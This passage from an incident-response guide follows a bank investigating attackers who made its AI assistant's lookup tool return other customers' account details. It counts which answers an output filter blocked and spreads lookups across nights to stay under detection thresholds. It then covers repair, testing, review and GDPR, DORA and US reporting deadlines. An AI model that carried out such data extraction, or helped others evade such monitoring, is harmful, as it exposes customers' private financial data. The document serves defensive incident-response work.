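A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so replaying an attack may not reproduce it, whereas investigators of an ordinary break-in can often rerun the attacker's program and get the same result. If a prompt extracts data in 5% of runs, there is a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that ten replays will all fail, and it takes 59 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak. Ten clean replays therefore do not show that the customer's data was safe. CoSAI recommends preserving the raw outputs for this reason. Lambros adds that forensics fails unless responders captured a "reproducibility envelope" before the incident. For the bank, that would mean the versions, settings and retrieved documents behind each answer.

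According to the logs, the attackers made 21 lookups between 01:05 and 02:52. Ten used account numbers that did not exist. The other 11 returned real customers' details to the model, but the filter blocked seven of the answers, so the attackers received the details of four customers. If the bank had only had records of the tool calls, it would have had to assume that all 11 were exposed.

Investigators then search the previous 90 days for the same pattern. They find two more disclosures from six weeks earlier, when somebody made about three lookups a night, too few to trigger the threshold rule. The refusals and the lookups were in different sessions, so the sequence rule missed them too. That brings the total to six customers.

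CoSAI recommends using an AI model to help read the logs, but warns that attackers can target such tools. Hackers reportedly did this to the log-reading agents that Check Point described. The bank therefore runs its model in an isolated environment and doesn't let it change or delete records.

### What the provider knows

The provider may know things that aren't in the bank's logs, such as whether its own classifiers flagged the prompts, whether other customers received similar ones, and whether it changed the model or its safeguards that week. The investigators immediately ask it to preserve its records. If it deletes logs after 30 days, its record of the earlier disclosures is already gone, and under a zero data retention contract it may have no text at all. The provider can answer more easily if the bank sent a safety identifier for each customer, because it can then search for six codes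 instead of searching all the bank's traffic.

CoSAI makes providers responsible for the model's robustness, its built-in safeguards and the computers that run it. Customers are responsible for prompts, filtering within the application, compliance and incident detection. Under that division, the bank had to detect this attack itself. CoSAI says contracts should define each side's role in an incident, but does not say how quickly a provider should hand over logs or warn customers about a change to a model. If a bank's contract does not settle these questions, the bank may have to wait in the provider's ordinary support queue. CoSAI (2026) lists a separate Shared Responsibility Framework among its later publications.

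### Repair and return to service

In ordinary software, engineers can often fix a flaw by correcting a few lines of code. The bank's engineers consider three options.

They could tighten the filter that already stopped seven of the 11 answers. This takes a day, but a stricter filter will block more honest questions, and attackers can look for wording it doesn't recognise. They could also move to a newer model that follows its instructions more reliably. That might help, but it could change how the assistant answers thousands of unrelated questions, and the provider decides which versions are available.

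The third option is to change the lookup tool so that it takes the customer's identity from the login and refuses every other account, whatever the model requests. This follows MITRE's recommendation that an agent acting for a user should have no permissions that the user lacks, and that a shared tool should work under the restrictions of the agent that calls it. The change takes longer because engineers have to connect the tool to the older ownership records, but it is worth doing because the protection no longer depends on the model or on recognising an attack. The bank also tightens the filter, in case the ownership records contain mistakes.

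Testing has to allow for the AI's answers varying between runs. If the engineers replay the attack 300 times and nothing leaks, they can be 95% confident that the leak rate for those prompts is below 1%, but the result doesn't cover prompts they haven't tried. The new permission check is ordinary code, so they can test it separately with fixed cases, including joint accounts and the woman with power of attorney. RAND recommends documenting and reviewing changes to code and configuration. Lambros wants recovery to produce evidence for governance as well as a repaired system. For the bank, both mean keeping a record of what changed, who approved it and which tests it passed.

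CoSAI recommends a gradual return with closer monitoring and management approval at key stages. The bank restores lookups for 5% of customers the following Monday and for everyone two days later. The threshold rule stays in place and now counts refused lookups, so it still shows when somebody is probing.

### The review

CoSAI recommends holding a review within one to two weeks of resolving an incident, to find causes instead of assigning blame. In its review, the bank finds that the lookup tool had too much access from the start and that both rules covered too short a period. It links refusals across sessions and adds a weekly count for each login, in line with MITRE's advice to combine short-term limits with longer quotas.

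The review also has to decide how quickly the bank responded. Software stopped the lookups five minutes after the first alert, but nearly two hours after that night's first hostile lookup and six weeks after the first known leak. A company that reports only the five-minute figure will look much better than it should.

There is little to compare these times with. Brennen says few organisations are prepared for AI failures but gives no figure, and Perry does not say how much AI infrastructure goes unlogged. Saul says organisations deploy AI faster than they update their response plans, but also gives no numbers. All three work for organisations that sell or promote preparation for such incidents. Their agreement is some evidence that monitoring is patchy, but it does not show what share of companies monitor their AI systems or how long a typical response takes.

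Official guidance was also unfinished in 2026. In May, Raunak and Cihon announced plans to update NIST's advice on attacks against AI and to write new recommendations on misuse and malfunction. Nelson (2026) asked in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* which real incidents would justify changing NIST's general incident guide at all. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported that NIST expected to publish a separate cybersecurity profile for AI that summer.

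### Who has to be told, and when

CoSAI names the main reporting laws and advises companies to consult a lawyer, but it gives no deadlines, so those below come from the laws and the rules made under them. The GDPR is the EU's data protection law, and DORA is its law on the digital resilience of financial firms.

| Law | Who must report, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The bank, to the data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk |
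| GDPR | The bank, to affected customers | Without undue delay, if the risk to them is high |
| GDPR | A provider that handles data for the bank, to the bank | Without undue delay after becoming aware of a breach |
| DORA | The bank, to its financial supervisor | For a major incident, 4 hours after classifying it as major and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, with further reports later |
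| New York's cybersecurity rules for financial companies | The licensed branch, to the state's financial regulator | 72 hours after determining that a reportable incident occurred |
| New York's breach law | The bank, to affected residents and state authorities | 30 days after discovery for the residents |
| California's breach law | The bank, to affected residents | 30 days after discovery, and a copy to the attorney general within 15 days of that notice if more than 500 residents are affected |

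At 03:40 on Tuesday, the analyst was confident there had been a leak, so the bank has until 03:40 on Friday to inform the data protection authority. The investigation will probably still be under way, but the GDPR lets companies send information in stages. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend the deadline to 96 hours and limit reports to high-risk breaches, so a company should check which version is in force. The bank would be wise to warn all six customers immediately, because a criminal who knows somebody's balance and recent payments can impersonate the bank convincingly.

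DORA applies if the incident counts as major, which depends on criteria such as the services affected, the number of clients and the loss of data. The New York regulator's rules cover, among other things, incidents that affect a licensed company and that the company must report to another government body. An incident reported to the Irish authority could therefore also have to be reported in New York if it affects the branch.

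The state breach laws may not apply. They cover only the kinds of data they list, such as a social security number, or an account number together with the code needed to use it. They would not usually cover a name, a balance and some recent payments, although the GDPR protects all of these as personal data.

The provider can have its own reporting duties. NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity law, requires cloud companies to give an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A misused lookup tool at one bank would hardly qualify, but a break-in at the cloud company itself might. The EU's AI Act mainly requires providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general models to report serious incidents. An assistant that only reads out balances would not normally be a high-risk system. California's law on frontier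 AI requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but it addresses catastrophic risks and would not cover this leak.

Sharing information about the attack with CISA under its playbook is voluntary. CIRCIA, a 2022 US law, requires critical infrastructure companies to report major incidents to CISA within 72 hours, but only once the agency's final rule takes effect. Before sharing details with anyone outside, the bank has to remove customers' data from the prompts and answers. CoSAI says this extra work is one reason companies often share nothing.
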